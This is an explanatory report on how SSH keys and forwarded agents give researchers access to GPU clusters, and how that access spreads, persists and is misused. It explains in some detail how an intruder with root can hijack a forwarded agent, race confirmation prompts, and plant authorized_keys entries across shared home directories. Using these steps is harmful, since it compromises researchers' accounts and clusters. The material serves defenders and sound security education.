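# SSH keys and agent forwarding between research laptops and GPU clusters: how access spreads, persists and is misused

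## How researchers reach a GPU cluster: SSH keys, agents and login nodes

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to remote machines, running commands on them and copying files over an encrypted connection. Researchers usually use it to reach a GPU cluster, a group of networked computers with graphics processors for training machine-learning models and running other heavy computations. Most clusters use OpenSSH, a free implementation maintained by the developers of the OpenBSD operating system. An SSH server can accept a password, but many research centres now require a cryptographic key, which researchers keep on their own laptops.

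A working session often involves four machines. The researcher connects from a laptop to a login node, the shared machine through which all users enter the cluster. A job scheduler then assigns a GPU node, which runs the computation, and at some point the researcher fetches code from a server such as GitHub. Only the first connection starts from the laptop, where the researcher's private key is stored. Most of the habits that worry security staff are ways of working around the key's absence from the other machines.

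### Setting up the laptop

A key pair consists of a private key, which the researcher keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Whoever can use the private key can log in wherever a server accepts the public one. OpenSSH includes a program that creates the pair and asks for a passphrase, which encrypts the private key file on disk. If the researcher presses Enter without typing one, the file is left unencrypted. The program runs none of the usual checks for a strong password, according to Davenport (2026) in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, a talk on a 2020 intrusion at the University of Bath.

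The public key goes to the server. *Managing SSH Connections using SSH-Agent Forwarding*, a guide from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), tells users to copy it from their laptop to their account on the centre's Expanse cluster, where it becomes a line in a file called authorized_keys. According to OpenBSD's *ssh* manual, this file lists the public keys that can be used to log in to the account, one per line, and the user can then log in without the account password. The key works until somebody deletes its line, unless whoever added the line set an expiry date.

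The known_hosts file on the laptop records the servers its user has connected to. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015) describe the first connection to a new server in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. The client displays the server's public key, the user compares it with a copy from another channel, and the client then stores it to recognise the server next time. By default, OpenSSH writes the server names into this file in readable form, but *ssh_config(5)*, the manual page for the client's settings, documents an option to hash them.

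The second is the client configuration file, which saves the researcher from typing long addresses and options. *Introduction to SSH Config and Tunneling* (Mahesh, 2025) gives researchers in Sweden a sample file with entries for GitHub and three clusters. Each cluster entry holds an address, a user name and the location of a private key. All four entries point to the same private key, and the three cluster entries also switch on agent forwarding, which makes the laptop's keys usable from the remote machine. Davenport calls known_hosts and the configuration file "the answer to a villain's prayer", because they show where a user has accounts and how to reach them.

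### What happens during a login

In *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (2006), Ylonen and Lonvick set out how a public-key login works in SSH-2, the current version of the protocol. By the time it starts, the two machines have already negotiated an encrypted connection and the client has checked the server's identity. That negotiation also yields a session identifier, a hash value unique to this one connection. The login then takes four steps:

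1. The client sends the user name, the name of the service it wants to start and a public key. A flag set to FALSE marks the message as a query, and it carries no signature.
2. The server checks whether the account accepts this key. An OpenSSH server normally looks for it in the account's authorized_keys file. If the key is there, the server sends back a message called PK_OK that repeats the key; if not, it sends a failure message and the client can offer another key.
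3. The client sends a signature made with the private key. The signed data start with the session identifier. After it come the message type, the user name, the service name, the word "publickey", a flag now set to TRUE, the name of the algorithm and the public key.
4. The server checks once more that the account accepts the key, and then uses the public key to verify the signature. If both checks succeed, the user is in, or the server goes on to a second test such as a one-time code if the site requires one.

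A client may skip the query and send the signature straight away. The query exists because signing takes some computation and may require the user to type a passphrase, which is wasted effort if the server will refuse the key.

The client never sends the private key in this exchange. A leaked signature is of little use, because it covers one session identifier and the next connection will have a different one. Descriptions of SSH often get this part wrong. For example, *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023) describes the server encrypting a challenge with the user's public key, which the client then decrypts and returns. SSH-2 has no such step, and Ed25519, the key type in the paper's instructions, can sign but cannot decrypt.

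The server requires only a valid signature, so the program that opens the connection does not need to hold the private key. It can get the signature from an SSH agent, a separate program that holds the key.

An agent is a program that holds unlocked private keys and signs login requests for other programs. The researcher types the passphrase once, when loading the key, and can then open many connections without typing it again. Other programs reach the agent through a socket, a special file that processes on the same machine use to communicate. The manual for Arch Linux's *ssh-agent* gives the default maximum lifetime of a loaded key as "forever", which in effect means until the agent stops or someone removes the key. Users can set a shorter limit; ARC Lessons, a course on research computing, uses one hour.

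### From the login node to a GPU node

The login node is usually an ordinary Linux machine shared by many users. File permissions keep users out of each other's files, but the administrator account, root, can override them. Some institutions let outside connections in at a single point. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah, for example, opens SSH to the internet on one gateway machine, and its staff and students reach its other machines through that gateway.

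Heavy computation does not belong on the login node, so researchers ask the scheduler for a share of the cluster. Mahesh demonstrates this on Dardel, a cluster at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The user logs in, asks the Slurm scheduler for four processor cores for one hour, finds the name of the reserved node, and opens a second SSH connection from the login node to that node. A request for GPUs follows the same pattern. Mahesh then adds a tunnel so that a notebook running on the compute node appears in the laptop's browser, and cautions that it is easy to run commands on the wrong machine. After two or three hops, the text of the prompt may be the only visible sign of which machine the user is on.

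Cluster nodes normally all mount the same home directory from a network file system. Ylonen and colleagues describe this arrangement as common wherever an organisation keeps its accounts in a central directory. SSH stores its files in the home directory by default, so a private key saved on the login node is also readable from every compute node. By adding one line to authorized_keys, a researcher or an intruder can gain access to the account on every machine that mounts the directory and accepts key logins.

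### Fetching code from the cluster

The researcher now wants to pull the latest version of a training script from GitHub, which can also identify users by SSH key. The command needs the key that is on the laptop, but it runs on the cluster. The researcher can copy the private key to the cluster or create a new pair there. People who create a new pair often leave the passphrase empty so that the command runs without a prompt.

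Agent forwarding is the third way, and many courses teach it as the careful one. SDSC recommends it as an alternative to "leaving keys (without passphrases!) sitting on your remote account", and ARC Lessons gives much the same reason for using it to move data between two remote systems. With forwarding on, the SSH server on the login node creates a socket there that relays requests to the agent on the laptop. When the researcher contacts GitHub from the login node, the SSH client on that node sends its signing request to this socket. The request travels through the existing connection to the laptop, where the agent signs it and returns the signature the same way. GitHub receives a valid signature, and neither the private key nor the passphrase has crossed the network.

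The advice is right about where the key stays, but anyone who can get past the file permissions on the login node can send requests to the same socket. OpenSSH leaves forwarding off by default for this reason, and both OpenBSD and *ssh_config(5)* include a caution about it. Mahesh's sample file turns forwarding on for all three clusters without a caution.

OpenBSD suggests that a jump host may be safer than agent forwarding. With the ProxyJump option, the client connects first to an intermediate machine, then runs a second, complete SSH login with the destination through that connection. The laptop does all the signing for both logins, so the intermediate machine only relays encrypted traffic and has no agent socket for others to misuse. A researcher can reach a GPU node through the login node this way if the site allows it.

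ProxyJump doesn't help with GitHub, though, because that connection has to start on the cluster. In LWN's 2022 *Comments on "Restricting SSH agent keys"*, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller, posting as djm, told people to use ProxyJump instead of agent forwarding whenever they can. Another reader gave working with a code repository on the remote server as a reason to forward anyway. People also combine the two options without much thought. In one of Mahesh's examples, the user jumps through one cluster to reach another and forwards the agent to the second, which protects the agent from the intermediate machine but still exposes it on the destination cluster.

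### Why keys multiply in research work

SSH access is harder to keep in order in research computing than at a company with a few servers and one IT department, partly because researchers accumulate accounts on different machines. Bath's cluster had about 400 users in 2020, half of them students. Davenport counts roughly 40 university machines of this kind in the United Kingdom at the time, along with about six regional ones and one national supercomputer. Users start on their local machine and move up to larger ones, and the heaviest users and their research students hold accounts "on as many machines as they can". Scientists at AWI, the German polar research institute, also work at several computing centres, which typically require SSH keys.

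The centres have good reasons to require SSH keys. People choose weak passwords and reuse them, and an attacker can try thousands of guesses, whereas a modern private key is practically impossible to guess. When SciNet, the supercomputing centre at the University of Toronto, prepared to drop passwords on its Niagara cluster, Ponce and van Zon saw the share of users logging in with keys rise from 38% in early October 2021 to 89% by mid-January 2022. The centre switched off password logins on 22 January. But requiring keys also makes every user responsible for protecting one, including newcomers from medicine, biology and machine learning who, as Ponce and van Zon point out, may never have had any training in such things.

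Suppose a researcher uses a laptop, an office desktop and a lab workstation, and has accounts on four clusters. Ponce and van Zon advise a separate key pair for each machine, always with a passphrase and never copied. The researcher then has three private keys and twelve lines in authorized_keys files, three at each site. When the laptop wears out, four of those lines should be removed, but the administrators at the four sites don't know the laptop existed. A researcher who ignores the advice and copies one key to all three machines needs only four lines, but has three copies to protect, and the theft of any one means replacing the key everywhere. Sharing one key is less work day to day, which probably explains much of its appeal.

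Long jobs and unattended transfers lead people to use keys without passphrases. Jobs on Bath's cluster could run for a week. If such a job has to copy its results to another centre on the fourth night, a forwarded agent works only if the laptop is still connected, and nobody is awake to type a passphrase. Ylonen and colleagues observe that keys for automated access usually sit in unencrypted files for this reason, and they argue that writing the passphrase into the script would add little security. They still recommend keys over passwords for automated work, because a server can restrict what each key may do. Long jobs also delay updates. According to Davenport, emptying the machine of running work before an update can take a week or more, and Bath updated its cluster about once a year. Known flaws that give an intruder root can therefore stay open for months on machines to which people forward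 their agents.

This leads to key sprawl, in which keys and authorized_keys entries accumulate without anyone counting them or assigning them owners. Davenport notes that administrators hold only the public key, so they cannot tell whether the private key is properly protected or which machines it is on. Ylonen and colleagues write that many organisations do not know how many keys give access to their systems or who has copies, and that an extra authorized_keys entry can go unnoticed for years. They cite no survey for this and have large companies in mind more than universities, and two of them worked for firms that sell key-management software. Nothing in the layout of a research cluster suggests that universities do better, but that is a guess without a count of their keys.

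These habits create three problems for defenders. An unencrypted private key that stays valid for years lets anyone who copies the file log in as its owner. A leftover entry, meaning an authorized_keys line that still works after its owner has left or no longer needs access, leaves an unmonitored way into the cluster. A forwarded agent allows agent hijacking, in which an intruder with root on the login node, or with access to the researcher's account there, can log in to other machines as the researcher without having the key.

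## Protocol analysis: private keys and authorized_keys entries

A copy of a private key file gives the same access as the original. If the file has no passphrase, a thief can use it immediately. The key works from any address that can reach the server, unless the site requires a second factor or limits where the key may log in from. The file has no expiry date. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner has no reason to notice.

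### How a passphrase protects the file

OpenSSH encrypts the private part of the file with an encryption key derived from the passphrase and a random value called a salt. The key-derivation function repeats a deliberately slow calculation for a set number of rounds. To unlock the file, the program repeats the calculation, decrypts the private part and checks whether it begins with two identical numbers. With a wrong passphrase, they almost never match.

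A thief who copies a private key file can test passphrases on their own computer. No server sees the attempts, so none can lock the thief out after repeated failures. Each file has a different salt, so the thief can't prepare a table of answers in advance. Each guess requires the full number of key-derivation rounds, so doubling the rounds doubles both the time per guess and the short wait when the owner unlocks the key. For years OpenSSH used 16 rounds by default. Davenport recommends 100, which makes each guess take about six times as long.

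Suppose a thief's hardware can try 10,000 passphrases a second at 16 rounds. It could try all 309 million or so combinations of six random lowercase letters in under nine hours, or in a little over two days at 100 rounds. Adding a seventh letter multiplies the work by 26, which is more than the extra rounds do. For four words picked at random from a list of 7,776, the search would take more than 11,000 years even at 16 rounds. Passphrases that people make up themselves are usually guessed much sooner, because a thief tries common words and patterns first.

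Old private key files may have much weaker protection. Until 2018, OpenSSH saved RSA keys by default in a format that runs the passphrase through a single round of MD5, a very fast hash function. Setting the passphrase again with a current version rewrites the file in the newer format, but copies already in a backup or in a thief's hands still open with the old passphrase. So after a suspected theft, the owner has to remove the public key from every server that accepts it.

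A passphrase protects a private key on a lost laptop or in a stolen backup. It helps little once malware is running under the user's account, because the malware can copy the key file and record the passphrase as the user types it. After the user loads the key into an agent, the malware can also request signatures for as long as it can reach the agent.

A site cannot enforce a passphrase rule at login, because the signature looks the same whether the key came from an encrypted file, an unencrypted one or a stolen copy. A centre can require passphrases in its terms of use, but it has to trust users to comply. NIST prefers smartcards for people who log in interactively and treats a password-protected file as the alternative (Souppaya, Scarfone and Feldman, 2016, *Securing Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*).

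### Why authorized_keys entries outlive people

A line in an authorized_keys file consists of optional restrictions, the key type, the public key and a comment. By default, OpenSSH fills the comment with a user name and the name of the machine that created the key pair. The server ignores the comment, and anyone who can edit the file can change it. A comment such as "anna@laptop" is therefore only a hint about the owner, and it may be years out of date. The line does not record who added it or when.

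The problem is worse in shared accounts. Suppose a lab has a service account that copies datasets between two centres, and a postdoc adds her personal key to it while fixing a broken transfer. When she leaves, the university closes her own account, but her key still gives access to the service account. The same thing happens when administrators put their personal keys in root's authorized_keys file. The server logs all these logins under the shared account's name, so only the key's fingerprint, a short hash of the public key, distinguishes one person from another.

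A machine image is a disk template from which a site or cloud provider sets up many machines. If the image contains an authorized_keys line, every machine made from it accepts that key. If an administrator deletes the line on a running node, it returns when the node is next reinstalled unless someone also corrects the image.

Ylonen and colleagues trace the wider problem to how organisations grant automated access. System administrators, vendors and integrators set it up ad hoc as part of other projects, with no standard process for ending it. Access is even easier to add on a research cluster, because users can usually edit their own authorized_keys files. A user can add a line in a few seconds without telling anyone, and it stays there until someone remembers it and removes it.

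### Resetting a password, disabling an account and removing a key

An intruder whose key is in `authorized_keys` can still log in after a password reset, because public-key login doesn't use the account password. Staff at Bath faced this problem in May 2020. A message from Isambard, a regional supercomputer, suggested disabling all SSH keys because they were probably how the attack was spreading. Davenport noted that this would cause users considerable trouble. The next morning he asked whether the team was invalidating all keys and passwords or only those on Bath's cluster. His timeline then records a compulsory password change for people who had used the cluster during the attack, but no decision about keys.

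Locking a password can mislead administrators in the same way. On Linux, the usual lock command makes the stored password unusable, but key logins still work on many systems. To disable the account itself, an administrator can set its expiry date in the past. A normally configured system checks that date whatever the login method. Sessions that are already open may continue until someone ends them.

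Disabling an account blocks every key listed in it, but not the same person's key in a shared account or at another centre. Removing a key from a file blocks it only there, and the account's password and other keys still work. If a student returns as a postdoc and the centre reactivates the old account, every entry left in it works again.

Where all nodes share a home directory, one line added to a user's authorized_keys file gives access to that account on every node that accepts key logins. An intruder who can run a program as the user, even inside a batch job, can add such a line without administrator rights. An intruder with root on one node can act as other users and add a line for each person whose home directory is mounted there. Reinstalling the node does not remove these lines, because the files are on the file server.

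Some sites configure the Slurm scheduler to let users SSH only into compute nodes where they have a job running. This limits casual movement between nodes, but an intruder with a working key can still enter through the login node and submit a job.

### Restricting an entry

In OpenSSH, whoever writes an `authorized_keys` entry can put restrictions before the key. These restrictions are most useful for automated transfers, which come from a known machine and do one thing.

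The "from" option lists the addresses from which a key may be used. It stops a thief who copies the key to another computer from logging in, but not an intruder working on the permitted machine. The option suits a data server with a fixed address better than a laptop that moves between home, office and conference hotels. It also loses much of its value if all outside users connect through one gateway, because their logins all come from the gateway's address.

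A forced command makes the server run one specified program whatever the client requests, so a key for nightly backups can start only the backup program. The protection depends on that program. If it can write anywhere in the home directory, an intruder can use it to add an unrestricted line to authorized_keys. A forced command also does not disable port forwarding, so an intruder may still be able to use the key to tunnel into the cluster's internal network.

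The "restrict" option in an authorized_keys entry turns off port forwarding, agent forwarding, X11 forwarding and interactive terminals, and it will also cover any restrictions that OpenSSH adds later. It does not limit which commands the key can run, so administrators usually combine it with a forced command.

The "expiry-time" option makes the server refuse a key after a given date. This is the simplest way to deal with leftover entries, particularly for visitors and students whose leaving date is known. But someone has to set the date on each line, and a date that falls in the middle of a long project will lead to complaints and then extensions. Expiry also doesn't prevent misuse before the date.

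All four options are weak on an ordinary cluster because the user owns the authorized_keys file. A user who finds a restriction annoying can delete it, and an intruder in the account can add another key without restrictions. A site can avoid this by configuring the SSH server to read keys from a directory that only root can change, but the site must then handle every key request itself.

### Revoking a key on the server

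An administrator can also give the SSH server a list of revoked public keys. The server refuses those keys for every account on the machine, including shared accounts and root. When a key is known to be stolen, revoking it is quicker than finding every file that contains it. The list can identify a key by its hash, which helps when an incident team at another centre sends only fingerprints.

The revocation list protects only servers that have a current copy. SSH has no worldwide register of revoked keys, so a centre that revokes a stolen key protects its own machines, but GitHub and the other centres must revoke it separately. Revocation does not end open sessions, and it blocks only keys that the defenders have identified. If an intruder has also added a new key, that key will still work after the stolen one is revoked. Administrators should test any change to the list, because OpenSSH refuses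 all public-key logins if it cannot read the file.

### NIST's vulnerability categories and life-cycle rules

NIST IR 7966 (Ylonen and colleagues, 2015) sorts the weaknesses of SSH access into seven categories. Souppaya and colleagues summarise them in a bulletin for organisations in general, so the examples below apply them to a research cluster.

| NIST category | Example on a research cluster |
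|---|---|
| Vulnerable SSH implementation | The login node runs an SSH server with a known flaw because long jobs delayed the update. |
| Improperly configured access controls | A server accepts key logins to root although the site meant to forbid them. |
| Stolen, leaked, derived and unterminated keys | Malware copies a key from a laptop, or a former student's key still works. |
| Backdoor keys | Someone adds an entry that avoids the site's monitored route for administrators. |
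| Unintended usage | A key meant for file transfers also carries a tunnel. |
| Pivoting | An intruder finds keys on one cluster and uses them to enter the next. |
| Lack of knowledge and human errors | An administrator makes one configuration mistake, and nobody notices it for years. |

The categories overlap, so the scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a way to count incidents. For example, a postdoc's forgotten key in a service account is an unterminated key, but it also works as a backdoor key, and an intruder who found the private half could use it to pivot.

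Under NIST's rules, one person requests access, another approves it, and an administrator installs the key. The organisation then logs every use, reviews the access periodically and terminates it when the need ends. Every key should use an approved algorithm, be long enough and have a maximum lifetime. Keys for automated processes should also have command and source restrictions. For existing systems, NIST recommends an inventory of all keys and the access each one gives, which Souppaya and colleagues consider practically impossible to compile by hand.

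These rules assume that an administrator installs the keys. When users edit authorized_keys themselves, a key can start working before anyone has requested or approved it, and reviewers start with a list of keys that nobody can match to a request. A university could still adopt the review step with little effort, for example by requiring users to confirm their keys once a year and removing any that are not confirmed.

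It is unclear whether NIST has revised the report since 2015. The appendices of the 2015 version are out of date because they refer to Revision 4 of NIST's catalogue of security controls and version 1.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, both of which NIST has replaced. That version also predates the "expiry-time" option, which OpenSSH added in 2018. Its advice on requests, reviews and termination is less dated than its advice on algorithms.

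### Why short RSA keys become weaker

An attacker can sometimes calculate an RSA private key from its public key instead of stealing it. The public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Public keys are easy to collect, and GitHub publishes those of its users. The size of the number is fixed when the key is created, so the key becomes easier to break as computers and factoring software improve.

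OpenSSH created 1024-bit RSA keys by default until 2005, then 2048-bit keys until 2019, and 3072-bit keys since. A 1024-bit RSA key in an authorized_keys file is therefore probably either very old or created by someone following old instructions.

Researchers measure progress in factoring by attempting published challenge numbers, and they use the results to recommend key lengths. The record in 2020 was 829 bits, and *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) notes that current practice already called for at least 2048. Eric Lu broke that record on 3 September 2026 by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260, and Gudipati (2026) recorded the result in a database of primes, in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's Claude model. Weis (2026) published both primes in *RSA-896*, so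 anyone can check the result by multiplying them. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

The distance from 896 bits to the keys that people use can be estimated. For the fastest known general method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

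exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to break as RSA-896 and would take some 900 GPU-years, or about a month on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. A 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to break as RSA-896, a figure also given by the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), and would take about a trillion GPU-years. These numbers are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms, and the last stage of the method needs a lot of memory and fast links between machines. Even if either figure were off by a considerable amount, a large organisation could still break a 1024-bit key but not a 2048-bit one.

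In November 2026, 1024-bit RSA keys became even easier to attack. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge signatures for these keys and to factor them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to the same article.

For SSH, factoring is a more serious threat than forging signatures without the private key. An attacker who factors a researcher's 1024-bit key obtains the private key and can log in wherever a server still accepts the public key. A forged signature is valid for only one session, so the attacker needs a new one for each login and has to finish it before the server drops the connection, by default after two minutes. A method that needs hours for each signature would fail, but one that does most of the computation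 in advance might succeed.

Breaking a login key does not decrypt recorded SSH sessions, because the two machines agree on the encryption keys separately. These results also don't help anyone guess a passphrase. Since 2022, administrators have been able to set the smallest RSA key the OpenSSH server will accept. The default was 1024 bits when the setting was introduced, so a site that wants a minimum of 2048 or 3072 may have to raise it.

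### What should replace them

For years the usual advice was to replace an old RSA key with an Ed25519 key, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. Davenport was still recommending Ed25519 in June 2026. That advice became doubtful on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement, which refers to recent discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

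Specialists disagree about whether Ed25519 is affected. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, including Ed25519's family and the smaller elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the new list might look the same even if there were no new attack. Hurst is right that the wording cannot show whether Ed25519 is affected, but a site can stop issuing new Ed25519 keys without knowing, since alternatives exist.

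OpenSSH's developers acted within a day. On 3 December, Damien Miller made P-384 the default for new keys in the development version, according to *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (rueda, 2026). The default had been Ed25519, according to *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (Linuxiac, 2026). Miller also moved a hybrid signature that combines Ed25519 with ML-DSA, a post-quantum algorithm, to the top of the preference list. An attacker would have to break both algorithms to forge a hybrid signature.

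Hybrid keys are not yet practical everywhere. They require OpenSSH 10.6, which came out in October 2026, and clusters that update once a year may not have it for some time. GitHub's documentation still lists only RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 keys, according to McDaniel's *A Quick Guide to Upgrading Your GitHub SSH Keys for Post-Quantum Cryptography*. For now, a researcher who needs one type of key for both GitHub and a cluster can use an ECDSA P-384 key or an RSA key of at least 3072 bits, but will probably have to replace it again.

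Removing an old key from every account that lists it is harder than creating its replacement. A forgotten `authorized_keys` entry for a laptop that its owner wiped years ago is normally harmless, because the private key no longer exists. But if the key's algorithm is weak enough for an attacker to calculate the private key from the public one, the attacker can use the entry to log in.

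## Protocol analysis: forwarded agents on shared login nodes

Agent forwarding keeps the private key on the laptop, but while the forwarded connection is open, an intruder who controls the login node can use it to log in to other machines as the researcher.

### How a signing request reaches the laptop

Suppose a researcher logs in with forwarding switched on and then fetches code from GitHub.

1. The SSH client on the laptop asks the SSH server on the login node to forward the agent.
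2. The server creates a socket on the login node that only the researcher's account may open. It puts the socket's location in an environment variable, which every program started in the session inherits.
3. Git starts a second SSH client, this time on the login node. The client reads the variable, connects to the socket and asks which keys the agent holds.
4. The request travels through the existing connection to the laptop, and the agent's list of public keys returns the same way.
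5. The client on the login node offers one of the keys to GitHub. If GitHub accepts it, the client sends the login data to the agent for signing and passes the signature on to GitHub.

The agent accepts only a few kinds of request. *SSH agent restriction*, a design note by Miller from January 2022, lists adding and deleting keys, listing public keys and making signatures. None of these returns a private key, so an intruder on the login node cannot copy one through the agent. But until 2022 the agent treated forwarded requests exactly like local ones, because the protocol gave it no way to tell them apart. *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022) describes this as arguably an old design mistake.

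File permissions keep other ordinary users away from the socket, but not root or the researcher's own programs. If the researcher installs a malicious Python package on the login node, its code runs under the researcher's account and can read the socket's location from its environment. It can then use the agent without a passphrase, and by default nothing appears on the laptop's screen.

### What an intruder can do while the connection is open

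An intruder who hijacks the agent can list its public keys and then try them on other machines. The researcher's known_hosts file and command history on the cluster suggest which machines to try. Each login comes from the cluster's address and uses the researcher's real key, as it would if the researcher had made the connection.

The socket stops working when the researcher disconnects, but many researchers stay connected all day. Disconnecting also doesn't end sessions that the intruder has already opened to other machines, because SSH needs the user's signature only at login. On those machines, the intruder can add their own public key to an authorized_keys file in seconds and later log in without the agent. An intruder hijacked forwarded agents in this way at the messaging project Matrix.org in 2019.

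GitHub is a partial exception. A user cannot add a key to a GitHub account over SSH, so the intruder cannot plant one there through the agent. They can still copy private repositories and push changes to any repository the researcher can write to. A small change to a training script would then run on every machine that pulls it.

How far the intruder gets depends on which keys the agent holds. SDSC has users create a key specially for Expanse and then check that the agent contains only the keys they wanted. If that key opens only Expanse and GitHub, a hijacked agent gives access to those two. Mahesh's sample configuration uses one key for GitHub and three clusters, so an intruder with root on any of the clusters could reach the other two and GitHub.

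### Why sites give different advice

SDSC and ARC Lessons teach users to forward their agent so that unencrypted keys stay off the cluster. Funtoo's *OpenSSH Key Management, Part 3* had already warned in 2002 that an intruder with root on a machine can extract decrypted keys from an agent running on that machine. With forwarding, the decrypted keys exist only in the laptop's memory.

An earlier version of *Securing your account*, from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the national research-computing organisation, told users to avoid forwarding an agent to any remote machine. It explained that the clusters use host-based trust, in which each machine in a cluster accepts users already authenticated on another, so users don't need a key to move from a login node to a compute node. The Alliance later deleted that explanation and narrowed the warning to machines "which you do not trust".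 Users therefore have to decide for themselves whether to trust a login node they share with hundreds of strangers.

Two other pages from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada are more specific about forwarding. *SSH configuration file* explains that someone with root access on a compromised server could use the forwarded agent to reach another host without the user's knowledge. It advises forwarding only when necessary, with a prompt on the laptop each time the agent is used. But *Using SSH keys in Linux* tells people who work with GitHub from the cluster that they will need forwarding, and shows how to enable it for one cluster but says never to enable it for all hosts.

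GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* also warns against enabling forwarding for every host. That setting exposes the agent to any server the user logs in to, including ones that don't need access to it. Yet GSI's *SSH Agent* page (2023), written for users of the German heavy-ion research centre's accelerator systems, gives that setting as its example. The same page warns that a security scan automatically deletes unencrypted private keys. Local guides can also be less cautious than the centres whose clusters they cover. UBC Brain Circuits' *Set Up an SSH Key*, a lab guide from the University of British Columbia, tells users to turn forwarding on permanently for the Canadian clusters.

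These sites disagree mainly about which danger to put first. SDSC and GSI want to prevent the theft of key files, while the Digital Research Alliance of Canada is concerned about an intruder who already has root. None of them defends unencrypted keys on a cluster, and the alliance calls them "a huge security hole".

### Forwarding, stored keys and ProxyJump compared

The table assumes an intruder with root on the login node.

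| Method | What the intruder can use | Who else could use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted key on the cluster | The key itself, from any machine | Any program in the researcher's account, and anyone with a copy or backup of the home directory | Until every server stops accepting the public key |
| Encrypted key on the cluster | The encrypted file, and the passphrase if the researcher types it there | Anyone with a copy who can guess the passphrase | The same, once the intruder has the passphrase |
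| Forwarded agent | Signatures from the keys in the agent | Any program in the researcher's account on that node | Until the researcher disconnects, although sessions and entries created by then remain |
| ProxyJump through the login node | No signatures, only encrypted traffic to relay | Nobody | No access to the agent at any time |

Forwarding is safer than a stored key against an intruder who breaks in after the researcher has disconnected, because there is no agent left to hijack, while a key file stays on the login node. Forwarding is also safer if a backup is stolen, since the backup could include a key file but not a usable agent.

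The comparison is less clear when the stored key gives less access than the agent does. GitHub lets a project accept a "deploy key", which works for a single repository and can be read-only. An intruder who steals a read-only deploy key from the cluster can read one project's code, while one who hijacks an agent with the researcher's usual keys can log in to several computing centres. For a job that only needs to pull code, an unencrypted read-only deploy key may be the smaller risk, even though it breaks the general rule about key files. SDSC's advice makes the most sense when the alternative is storing a copy of the researcher's main key on the cluster.

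ProxyJump exposes the least and should be the first choice when the researcher only needs to pass through the login node. However, it protects only the agent and the traffic. Someone with root access on the login node can still add a key to the researcher's authorized_keys file, and that key also works on the destination node if the two nodes share a home directory. The researcher also has to check the destination's host key on the first connection. Otherwise the login node could pose as the destination and, if the researcher has also switched on forwarding, gain access to the agent.

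ProxyJump cannot help when the work has to start on the remote machine. Besides Git, readers of Edge's article mentioned tools that manage many servers from one place, copies between two remote hosts and services reachable only from inside a network. Copying between hosts is becoming a weaker reason to forward an agent. In October 2026, OpenSSH (2026) began to retire an option that runs the copy on a remote host, partly because it needs credentials there. OpenSSH's copy program now routes the data through the user's machine by default. That keeps the agent off the cluster, but few people will want to move several terabytes of training data through a laptop.

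### Confirmation prompts and the race for approval

A user can mark a key so that the agent asks for permission before each signature. This stops an intruder from using the key while the researcher is asleep, and an unexpected prompt warns the researcher that something is wrong. Miller notes that few people use the option.

An intruder with root on the login node can exploit the timing of confirmation prompts. Suppose the researcher starts a Git command there and expects a prompt. The intruder can see the command start and send their own request to the agent just before Git's. The prompt on the laptop names the key but not the destination, so the researcher approves it, and the intruder logs in to another cluster. A second prompt then appears for Git's request, but most people would probably assume a glitch and approve that too.

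Hardware keys that require a touch have the same problem, as Miller pointed out in the discussion of Edge's article. Prompts also lose much of their value when they are frequent. If a script opens 40 connections, the user gets 40 prompts and is unlikely to read them after the first few.

bernat.ch's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* combines the prompt with a separate agent that holds a single key. A hijacker can then use only that key and still needs an approval each time. The race remains, but the intruder has much less to win. A short lifetime for the loaded key helps in a similar way, because the agent drops the key even if the researcher forgets to log out.

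### Destination constraints

The prompt could not name the destination because the data that an agent signs for an ordinary login do not name the server. Only the session identifier is tied to the connection, and it looks like random data, so a request to log in to GitHub looked much the same as one to log in to another centre's cluster.

OpenSSH 8.9, released in February 2022, introduced destination constraints, which limit the servers a key can be used to log in to and the hosts it can be used through. These constraints depend on two additions to the protocol.

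The first addition, session binding, lets the agent identify which SSH connection a request belongs to. Every SSH server signs the session identifier with its host key during the initial key exchange. When the SSH client opens a connection to the agent, it now passes on the host key, the session identifier and this signature, along with a flag that distinguishes forwarding from an ordinary login. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, the agent verifies the signature, rejects any session identifier it has already seen on that connection and otherwise records the binding. If the researcher forwards the agent through several machines, each SSH client along the way adds a binding, which gives the agent an ordered list of servers to compare with the constraints.

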